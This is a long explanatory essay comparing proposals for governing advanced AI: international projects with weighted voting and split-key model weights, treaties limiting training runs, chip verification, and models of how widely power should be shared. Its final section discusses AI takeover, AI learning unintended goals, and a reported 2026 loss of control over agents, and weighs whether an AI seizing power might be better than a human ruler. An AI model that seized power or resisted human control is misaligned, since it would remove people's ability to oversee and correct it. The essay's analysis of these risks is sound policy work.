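Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat. It tentatively favors such a project over the alternatives but treats the details as uncertain. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. A large lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

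Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would have 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23%, though only countries could vote.

A member is decisive if its vote could ever change a result. On ordinary questions, only the United States would be decisive, because its 52% of the vote would outweigh the other members' combined 48%. The project would be under single control for those decisions, and in the earlier example the danger would be 10%.

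Major questions, including releasing a model, choosing the company that builds it and setting limits on what the AI is told to value, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would keep its veto, but it would need at least five other founders to agree before it could pass a measure. This design would be very safe on major questions but rather prone to deadlock. If each founder had the same chances of turning bad and of wrongly objecting as before, the chance that enough of them turned bad would be at most 0.004%, while a needed step would fail at least 44% of the time.

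However, the voting clause in the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' rule. Without that rule, the allies' influence would depend on who bought the 23%. If companies bought all of it, countries would hold 77 of the original 100 points, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of the votes, enough to decide everything alone. If China joined and bought 15 points, China and the United States could together outvote all the other founders. The founders' rule matters far more to the smaller members than a few extra percentage points would.

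The list of major questions does not include starting a new training run. A policy on responsible scaling would constrain such runs and would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, but the United States could decide anything the policy left open.

Votes help only if the strongest member respects them, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought suggests encrypting the model's weights and giving each founder a part, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy better than a running one, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to use it, so the data centres would also have kill switches available to the leaders of every founding country. If each founder could use the switch alone, each could veto the whole project. If each had a 5% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one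 would do so that year would be 37%.

The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips from a joint project with its allies. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment if the United States went ahead alone. Forethought advises them to form a bloc before talks begin, since they would have more bargaining power together. They would have the best chance to use that power before the project existed.

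### Spreading shares or laboratories instead of votes

Countries could also share in AI by buying into the companies that build it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AI companies, which the host country would regulate but promise not to seize. A single foreign country might own up to about 20% of a company. Bostrom thinks that property law is better tested than any new international body, and that foreigners with a stake in an American company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

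He compares this with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everybody has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. So share ownership, although very unequal, would exclude fewer people than the national project.

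That comparison covers ownership better than control. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of a company's shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. In a comment on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a reader accepts the model only if the company heavily dilutes the voting rights of its early shareholders, who would have little reason to agree. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, many more people could buy a stake in a leading developer, but its trust can elect a majority of the directors, so buying shares brings less control than in an ordinary company.

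Other governments could also influence the company by regulating its products at home, negotiating with the host, or seizing data centres on their own territory if the host broke its promises. But the host could still stop the company from training or releasing a model. Bostrom also expects law-making to be too slow for a fast takeoff, so the company might need regular meetings with senior officials, perhaps including the president. That would put one company and one head of government in close contact at the most dangerous time, when a power grab by the two of them is one of the main risks. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how a host government might treat a company that refused to cooperate.

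In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes spreading AI laboratories across several democracies. They would be independent non-profits, funded mostly by governments, that develop AI to defend humanity against rogue systems. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but keep much of it secret from everyone else, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

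In this design, each laboratory can build something dangerous without the others' permission, so safety depends on the others' ability to respond. If one laboratory lost control of an AI system, or its country became a dictatorship, the rest could respond with AI of similar strength. Suppose five laboratories each had a 10% chance of such a failure. The network would be safer than a single laboratory with the same chance only if the others could contain more than about four out of five failures. If they could contain nine out of ten, the chance of an uncontained failure would be about 5%.

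Sharing knowledge keeps any one laboratory from getting far ahead. It would also spread mistakes, since five laboratories using the same methods might all build the same flaw into their systems. A thief who broke into the least secure laboratory would get much of what the other four knew.

### Limits on everyone's AI

Countries that do not trust one another enough to share a project might still agree to limit their own projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.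 An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with the United States and China as its only members.

With two members who must both agree, the danger in the earlier example would be 1%, and a needed step would fail 51% of the time. Deadlock would be less of a problem under a halt than in a joint project, because the halt would continue unless both members agreed to lift it. But they could also disagree about how to respond when somebody broke the rules, and that deadlock would help the violator.

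Limiting the size of training runs would not be enough, because better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations four years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 80 times as many operations today. They would therefore also restrict research on more efficient AI, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

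Proponents of tracking researchers and centralising AI hardware acknowledge that these measures could help an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for someone who does not, since the monitoring would begin immediately.

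The plan in *AI 2040* would slow AI development and let it continue in several companies. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a ceiling on capability would rise at the same rate in the United States and China. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the best human experts while those systems worked on alignment. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

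It is less clear how the two main powers would vote. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, shout and threaten each other until China gives way. A critical review of *AI 2040* points out that treaties normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. The reviewer doubts that any procedure would suit both countries, because neither would let a third country break a tie.

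One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thinks that even without a better procedure, open research and the ability to destroy each other's computing power would improve on the present situation. Both would probably make a secret race harder. But the scenario's good results also depend on the two governments making wise decisions at several points, and their relative bargaining power is a poor indication of which one is right about a technical danger.

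*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* instead proposes an international organisation to control computing power. Its rules would at first resemble those of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose central authority could bind six countries by majority vote. Majority voting would prevent deadlock if the great powers were willing to be outvoted.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of AI would not settle what each country should give up. A deal that let Chinese companies catch up would appeal to Beijing but might be unacceptable to Washington, while one that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The Baruch Plan met much the same difficulty. China might also believe it could catch up without a deal. By Raschka's measure, its best open model was about three months behind the leading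 closed ones in December 2026. *AI 2040*'s author accepts that a confident China would have less reason to sign, but adds that the United States would then have more.

### Finding hidden chips

No government would accept limits that its rivals could secretly ignore. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts verification methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites and spies with little or no access to the country it is checking. Inspectors need the permission of the country they visit, and monitoring devices in chips depend on rules about how companies make and use the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

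Chips are easier to track than ideas because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues' agreement would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility. Alexander reports that the *AI 2040* team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Each country would then send auditors to the other's sites.

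If a country hid 1.5% of its chips, those chips would need more than five years to do a task that all its chips could do in a month. *AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would need over a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Better methods could shorten these times a great deal. If they cut the computing power needed for the task by two-thirds every year, then after four years the hidden chips could do it in less than a month.

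People disagree about whether AI research should be published under joint control. *AI 2040*'s plan would require companies to publish how they train their models so that outsiders could judge the dangers, while regulators tried to slow the discovery of more efficient methods. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader objects that researchers who share ideas freely will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader would rather limit advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with Americans and Chinese present in each other's laboratories. Another replies that both governments would then know of any such method, and each could use it without the other noticing. Neither policy offers much protection once a small, hidden cluster of chips is enough to build superintelligence, because small groups could use published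 methods and governments could secretly use restricted ones.

Some uses of AI would remain off limits to inspectors even if the chips were easy to find. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices with AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. A country might let inspectors visit a data centre but not examine its drones. Countries could therefore keep to an agreement on training while continuing an arms race with existing models.

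Inspection would also let governments learn a lot about their own citizens. The reviewer of *AI 2040* notes that most AI use would pass through computers the authorities could monitor. At the plan's maximum limits, only about one chip in a million would run a service guaranteed to keep no record of what its users asked. One author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. But inspectors would have to be able to confirm that private use was separate from training, or it would become a place to hide a covert project.

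### When a member leaves

Even an agreement that everyone can verify may end. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. A member that leaves an AI agreement takes its experts and hardware with it, so the others need to know beforehand what it could do with them.

In Forethought's project, a member that left with its part of the encrypted weights could not unlock the model, and the remaining members could still use it as long as they included six founders. A departing ally would lose its votes and its right to buy the best chips, but it could keep trading in AI products if it stayed in good standing. It would be much more serious if the United States left, because it would have half the computing power and probably the companies that built the model.

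*AI 2040* tries to make leaving the deal unattractive to both China and the United States. In a passage reproduced in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its centres in Mongolia before they could be seized. Both countries would then lack the hardware they needed for a race. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

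The threat has to be reliable because the plan also involves building many more data centres. If these survived the end of the deal, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. A country could also carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The reviewer suggests that China might end the deal deliberately if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. As with deterrence by sabotage, the two sides might also disagree about when a danger was serious enough to justify acting. These problems are smaller while the economy can still manage without AI, which is a reason to agree early on what counts as a violation and how to respond.

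### Would the coalition become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a danger that would arise if alignment worked and takeoff were fast. The project's board would decide what its AI was trained to do. As that AI became superintelligent, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone outside could respond. The board would then in effect govern the world, even if the founding treaty didn't call it a government. It might hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

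Forethought thinks a private company is least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can take it over first. Other countries might restrain a country that led in AI by threatening war or by refusing to supply its chip industry. A coalition would be harder to restrain this way because it would have more military power, fewer outside opponents and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Allies who joined would therefore trade some of their ability to restrain the United States from outside for votes in the coalition. Under the voting weights in Forethought's design, that trade is worthwhile only if the founders' rule holds.

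Forethought proposes designing the project as if it might become a government. Several democracies should run it, so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Their voting weights should be fixed, because weights that tracked population would reward a country for creating huge numbers of digital citizens after takeoff. If every country had an equal vote, each person in around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. However, fixed weights could eventually bear little relation to each country's population.

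The rules should also be temporary, so that nobody has to design a permanent world government in a hurry. In Forethought's draft treaty, members would agree on lasting arrangements within five years of building artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated their temporary rules on time, and the United States lost influence, as it had expected.

But a takeoff could be over in much less than five years. By then the country with the most control over the AI might no longer need the others, and could refuse any terms it disliked. The weaker members would have more leverage if the deadline came before the AI could replace the members' armies and workforces. The treaty would also need to specify what happens if talks fail. If the old rules continued, whoever benefited from them could stall. If all authority expired and the AI could not operate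 without renewed consent, every member would have a reason to agree, though each would also have a veto.

### The states left outside

Countries that expected the coalition to rule them might try to stop it by stealing the weights, building their own AI with fewer precautions, or attacking the data centres. Forethought proposes that the coalition offer non-members in good standing cheap access to AI, trade in AI products, part of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These non-members would together receive 10% of the shares, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the shares from the equal half.

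Most states outside the coalition would value a promise to respect their sovereignty more than a promise to share benefits, but they would also find it harder to believe. If the coalition could break the promise without consequences, they would have to trust its future leaders. The coalition could give them a stronger guarantee by handing over benefits during takeoff instead of afterwards, or by putting essential data centres in countries outside the coalition. It could also train the AI to refuse orders to attack states in good standing, and let those states' experts check the training. Each of these measures would give outsiders a little of the control the coalition was meant to keep among its members, and the data centres would be easier for a hostile state to seize.

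In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a looser coalition in which democracies share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Membership would be attractive enough to draw in more countries over time, ideally the whole world. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing modern soldiers, so he considers it very important that democracies stay ahead.

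In this coalition, each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so none would need the others' approval to train or release an AI system. The coalition would do little to stop an American president from misusing American AI. The other members could say that the United States no longer met the coalition's standards, but excluding the country with most of the world's AI computing power would hurt them more than it would hurt the Americans.

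Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the dangers Amodei describes would reach everybody. An engineered disease would spread beyond the coalition's borders, and poor countries with weak health systems might suffer most. Ryan argues that inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not only in friendly countries, and that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He points to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin talks on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

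Supporters of a smaller group reply that a global body would be slow and would give power to dictatorships. Forethought thinks a project led by the United Nations could stall in the Security Council. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join its own project. Ryan admits that inspection has failed before, but takes this as a reason to start early. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons, for example, collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

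The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of control. A few democracies could run the project while a much wider body inspected it and all other countries' projects. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has a similar division, since it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others joined in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons, so countries outside an AI coalition have reason to want stronger guarantees than a promise.

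## How the number of people in control shapes the long-run future

If the world gets through takeoff without a great war, an engineered plague or an AI takeover, whoever controls powerful AI can decide how to use far more wealth than anyone has today, perhaps including the resources of other galaxies. People disagree about the best use for it, so the outcome depends heavily on whose values count. A group of a million is more likely than a group of ten to include someone who wants the right thing, but also more likely to include someone who wants something terrible.

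Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, uses simple models to estimate that between 10,000 and a million people should share power for the future to be nearly as good as possible. The estimate doesn't consider whether the arrangement would be fair or whether those people came to power lawfully.

### How one rare person could matter

The first model, which Forethought credits to the philosopher William MacAskill, sorts the people in control into three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as they can with many kinds of flourishing life, and the model assumes this would be the best outcome. "Rivals" want to use the same resources for something incompatible, such as making copies of themselves, or want space to stay untouched. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, want a pleasant life for people in our own galaxy and care little about the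 rest of the universe.

After takeoff, these people bid for the universe at auction. The easygoers push up prices in the Milky Way. Distant galaxies, which make up nearly all of the universe, stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future therefore reaches B/(R + B) of its possible value.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a random group of N people includes at least one of either type is about 1 − e^(−2N/10,000). When it does, bodhisattvas' expected share of the two types is one half, because the types are equally common. The expected value of the future is therefore ½(1 − e^(−2N/10,000)), which is about 1% of the maximum with 100 people in control, 9% with 1,000 and 43% with 10,000. It never rises above 50%, because a larger group adds as many rivals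 as bodhisattvas on average.

Having more people in control raises the expected value of the future only if they can trade. If everyone kept an equal share of the universe and used it as they liked, the expected value would be one in 10,000 however many people there were, though adding people would make the result more predictable. In an auction, one bodhisattva among 10,000 people can buy almost everything, because hardly anyone else wants it. A council that decided everything by majority would lose most of this benefit unless its members could trade votes, because a bodhisattva would have only one vote in 10,000.

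Nobody knows how common these types are. Forethought estimates that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to use most of their resources to do good, that 10–50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1–100% of those who do would start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying these estimates gives a range from one bodhisattva in a million people to one in four. If rivals were ten times as common as bodhisattvas, the ceiling would fall from 50% to 9%, and increasing the number of people in control would not raise it.

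### People who would destroy everything

Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would ruin the future if they could. One might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached, or threaten to do so to extort concessions from others. The danger resembles misuse by one holder of AI among many, but the loss would be permanent and far larger. In the model, the future is worthless if even one destroyer shares power.

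If one person in a million is a destroyer, the chance that a group of N people includes none is about e^(−N/1,000,000). Multiplying the earlier result by this figure changes it little for 10,000 people but a lot for a million.

| People in control | Expected value with no destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
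| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | almost 0 |

Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are bodhisattvas, and concludes that adding people helps up to a total of about 10,000. In the worked example, the best number is about 5,500 if the rate is one in 10,000, 27,000 if it is one in a million, and 50,000 if it is one in 100 million. The best number varies so little because a group of that size very probably includes a bodhisattva already, so adding more people mostly adds risk.

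Forethought gives this model less weight than the other models because it doubts that one person could do so much damage alone. Other people would probably foresee the danger and could, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

### Goods that everyone values a little

The auction works because most people do not want distant galaxies. If most people wanted them for their own purposes, a few bodhisattvas could buy very little. William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor describe another way that having more people in control can help in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, even if they gain nothing from it personally.

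Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, and values a galaxy of happy strangers, whoever owns it, only a thousandth as much. Without an agreement, they all make simulations. If they all agree to create happy strangers instead, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies each worth a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better by everyone's own standards. In general, if people value the shared good at a fraction m of their private one, the deal is worthwhile once the number of people, N, is at least 1/m.

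*The value of moral diversity* offers a guess that m is between one and one in a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, a group of ten people would have a 17% chance of being large enough for the deal, a group of 10,000 would have a 67% chance, and a group of a million would always be large enough.

A single ruler has nobody to make the deal with. Forethought works through a case in which there is $100 trillion to spend and people care about necessities, simulations of themselves and a shared good:

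| Who decides | Necessities | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly all of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this case everyone values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so even four billion people would not have been enough.

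Everyone would prefer the others to pay for a shared good, and small groups can free-ride just as individuals can. In an example adapted from *The value of moral diversity*, there are two people from each of ten countries. Each person values money spent on their nation's glory at 80% of money spent on themselves, and money spent on the shared good at 11%. If all twenty spend one unit on the shared good, each gets 20 × 0.11 = 2.2. If one pair spends its money on national glory instead while the other eighteen people keep paying, each member of the pair gets 2 × 0.8 + 18 × 0.11 = 3.58. Every pair has this incentive, but if they all act on it, each person gets only 1.6.

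Governments usually use taxes to stop people from free-riding on shared goods. MacAskill and his co-authors had hoped that advanced AI would let people fund these goods through voluntary contracts, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop wanting a shared good so that they would not have to pay for it. MacAskill and his co-authors therefore favour spreading power widely among people who live under a government that can tax them. This is a reason to give many people a vote, but not to let many actors control AI independently with no authority over them.

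The result also depends on what people want. Some people might give a fixed share of their income to moral causes however much good it does, so coordination would not make them give more. People's private wants might also be limited. If nobody wanted more than $1 million for themselves, one ruler with $100 trillion would have nearly all of it left for other purposes, while ten billion people with $10,000 each would have nothing left over. A goal that everyone shares could also be bad, and Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as possibilities.

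A lone ruler might also pay for shared goods for a more speculative reason. If the universe is big enough, huge numbers of beings elsewhere may reason much as the ruler does. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. If the ruler paid to give strangers happy lives, that would be evidence that those beings were doing the same, so the ruler could count their spending as part of what the choice achieves. Such a ruler would act as if power were already widely shared. The number of people in control on Earth would then matter much less, but only if the ruler accepted this disputed theory and gave up a great deal to act on it.

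### Disagreement among equals

These models treat people's values as fixed, but people in control might change one another's minds. A dictator may be surrounded by people who depend on him and will not argue. Equals can argue, so Forethought expects a group to reflect better than one person. It thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of people in control from one to between ten and a hundred. The group would only benefit if its members disagreed to begin with and spent time with one another instead of with flattering friends and AI systems.

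Larger groups are also more likely to include someone with an unusual moral view that contains an important insight. For example, nearly everyone might care only about conscious experience and have overlooked another kind of good. People without power can argue for such a view, but they might not have enough AI labour to develop it, and the powerful could ignore them.

A group needs fewer of these champions if it includes a "superreflector", Forethought's term for someone who would have AI build the best case for every known moral system and then invent millions of new systems. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. A group of 10,000 would therefore probably include one, and adding more people would help little in this respect.

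### Between 10,000 and a million

Forethought bases its overall range of 10,000 to a million on these estimates, and thinks the true figure is probably higher. Extreme concentration of power is unfair, and people often achieve it through illegitimate means such as coups, which tend to bring bad people to power. The models also assume that twice the resources would always do twice as much good. If extra resources do less and less good, being sure of half the universe is better than an even chance of getting all of it or none, and having many people in control makes extreme results less likely.

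A more serious weakness is that the models treat the people in control as a random sample of humanity, although people who take power together usually resemble one another. If 10,000 people were in control but belonged to 100 factions, each with a single set of values, the first model should count them as 100 people, and the expected value would be 1% instead of 43%. Forethought thinks this weakness matters most for small groups, such as a few colleagues who carry out a coup from inside an AI company, and less where power passes to owners of capital in general.

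Even so, the models give some indication of which kinds of concentration would do the most harm. In the first model, the expected value stays the same when the number of people in control falls from eight billion to a million, but drops from 43% to 0.1% when the number falls from 10,000 to ten. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more diffuse changes, such as rising wealth inequality.

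The number of people in control can be very different from the number of AI projects. If there are three companies and each one's chief executive makes the final decisions, three people are in control. A single government project could put millions in control if voters could really decide what it did.

### Would absolute power improve a ruler?

Seth Herd, who debated access to AI with cousin_it in 2026, thinks having only one person in control would probably turn out well. He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but attributes this to the competition for power. Kings had reason to be ruthless because losing the throne risked torture and death, often for their families too. Herd thinks a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear.

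Herd also thinks greed and ignorance caused most of the suffering under past rulers. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output fell for years. An honest superintelligence would have told Khrushchev that tripling production was impossible. Superintelligence would also let a ruler make everyone richer than a king at a cost too small to notice. Herd argues that most people wish others slightly more good than harm, and that this slight preference would be enough to make a ruler generous when generosity costs so little.

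He expects such rulers to improve over decades or centuries as they talk to their AI and hear from critics. He puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. He stresses that he is very unsure.

cousin_it's view of history is much darker. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, which suggests that his behaviour depended on how much power he had over each. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone. But the early United States did not need Native Americans either, cousin_it points out, and that did not protect them. A ruler rich enough to be kind to anyone might prefer to be kind to new creatures of his own design.

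Others doubt that comfort would improve anyone. One reader argued that people usually grow morally because something in their lives is wrong, and that they first try to distract themselves from it. A superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and never faces difficulty. Such a child would be unlikely to become the best possible adult.

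Herd answers that the ruler doesn't have to grow. Telling the AI once to make people's lives better would be enough. That helps if the ruler is lazy, but it makes his first instructions very important. He might ask for something else first, such as a change to his own mind that left him with no wish to help anyone.

The AI would also influence what the ruler believes. Herd expects most people who reflect long enough to arrive at something like libertarian utilitarianism, in which everyone is free and the ruler cares about everyone's welfare while keeping plenty for his own projects. The same reader suspects that this expectation reflects Herd's own outlook more than most people's. An AI adviser could just as truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian, or a follower of an ideology it had invented for him. Whoever trained the adviser might then have more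 influence over the future than the ruler.

Rulers might not want honest advice. cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic lift its restrictions as an example of rulers not wanting AI to second-guess them. Herd replies that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence to flatter him, and would remember having asked. He thinks someone bold enough to seize control would see asking for flattery as weakness. But many successful autocrats have surrounded themselves with flatterers, and few seem to have seen it that way.

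Even if secure power did improve people, they would have to win it first. Ruthless people are more willing to do what a struggle for power demands, and Herd accepts that people with psychopathic traits are overrepresented at the top. He adds that others rise because people trust them, which is true where leaders need supporters but would be less true of a coup carried out with obedient AI. He acknowledges that a small group would probably be safer than a single ruler, because one terrible member would not have full control. But the members of a conspiracy choose one another, so they may all be terrible.

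Herd's optimism and Forethought's pessimism about a single ruler are partly compatible, because they use different standards. Herd calls a future good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would approve of it. An easygoer who made everyone on Earth rich and free would meet that standard, but if he left the other galaxies empty, that future would score close to zero on Forethought's first model. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a near-best future is very unlikely unless people try hard to bring it about. People who mainly want to avoid a terrible future have less reason to care about the difference between a good future and the best one.

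They disagree over what long reflection does to people. If secure power gave a ruler a 30% chance of becoming a bodhisattva, one ruler would reach an expected 30% of the possible value, and adding people would matter far less than it does at a chance of one in 10,000. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the inference that people would converge on the same ideals because most already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. One reason to doubt it is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having very different ultimate goals. Centuries of reflection might also be hard to speed up. Stefan Torges wrote in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming".

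### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

An AI that seized power for itself would not necessarily be worse than a human ruler, who might be terrible. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that the AI might be better, and he leans towards that view, though he presents the argument as a rough note.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and life still often rewards selfishness. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and can watch a system much more closely than anyone can watch a child. He found the models of early 2025 kinder and more honest than most people.

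But the AI systems and people who would seize power are not typical. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AI than about human values, and this wider range of possibilities makes the bad AI cases worse. Suppose, for example, that human values average 0 on a scale of goodness with a standard deviation of 1, that AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and that anyone below −2 would seize power. The AI systems that seized power would average about −3.6 and the humans about −2.4, even though AI is better on average.

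Davidson thinks this picture is too harsh on AI, because bad values are not the main reason an AI would seize power. An AI with good aims might do so if its developers had failed to teach it to accept human control. He also expects AI to care about things people can recognise as valuable, since it learns human concepts. People who seize power, though, are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is much less likely in AI. He gives one reason for hope similar to Herd's, that a ruler whose power is secure has less to gain by mistreating people.

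AI would also be more competent than a human ruler, and so less likely to make a catastrophic mistake with new weapons or in a confrontation involving threats. But a human ruler who took good advice from AI could avoid the same mistakes, so greater competence is a reason to prefer AI only over rulers who would not take that advice.

Davidson himself raises a strong objection. Developers were starting to train AI less to be helpful and honest and more to complete tasks in automated environments that reward success. That could produce systems driven to make steady progress and finish on time, with little interest in what the work is for. He thinks such an AI might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value.

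Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong were less confident. One thought Davidson would be right if developers kept to the older training methods, but expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, which makes it harder to give AI the intended values. Another pointed out that neural networks often learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. In one well-known case, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers that doctors had placed beside them in photographs. People could understand that mistake once they found it, but might not understand the goals of a far more complex system. In 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was trying to train to behave well, which has not helped Davidson's case.

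The risk of extinction is the strongest reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI with unintended goals. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, but such an AI might cause this as a side effect. As long as people survive, a later generation might recover its freedom, although lock-in would make that much less likely. One reader thought even a dictator would want other people around, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves others, such as being loved or feared.

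A defender of Davidson's view replied that Hitler kept some people alive partly because he needed them, and that with powerful AI he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with beings he preferred. AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, so a dictator's need for company might not save anyone. Some readers thought extinction would be better than rule by a person who wanted others to suffer and could keep them alive indefinitely.

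One commenter argued that better alignment research makes a difference only where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed, and that an almost aligned AI would probably keep some human values. A takeover by such an AI should therefore be less bad than the average AI takeover. Spreading AI among more developers may also lower the risk of a human takeover while raising the risk of an AI takeover. If adding a second developer changed each risk by four percentage points, the total chance of a takeover would stay the same, and the change would be an improvement only if a human takeover was worse.

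## Adding up the effects of one Western project against several

Adding a developer reduces some risks and increases others. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these risks in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). By "Western" they mostly mean the United States, where the government could create a single project by merging the existing ones or closing all but the leader.

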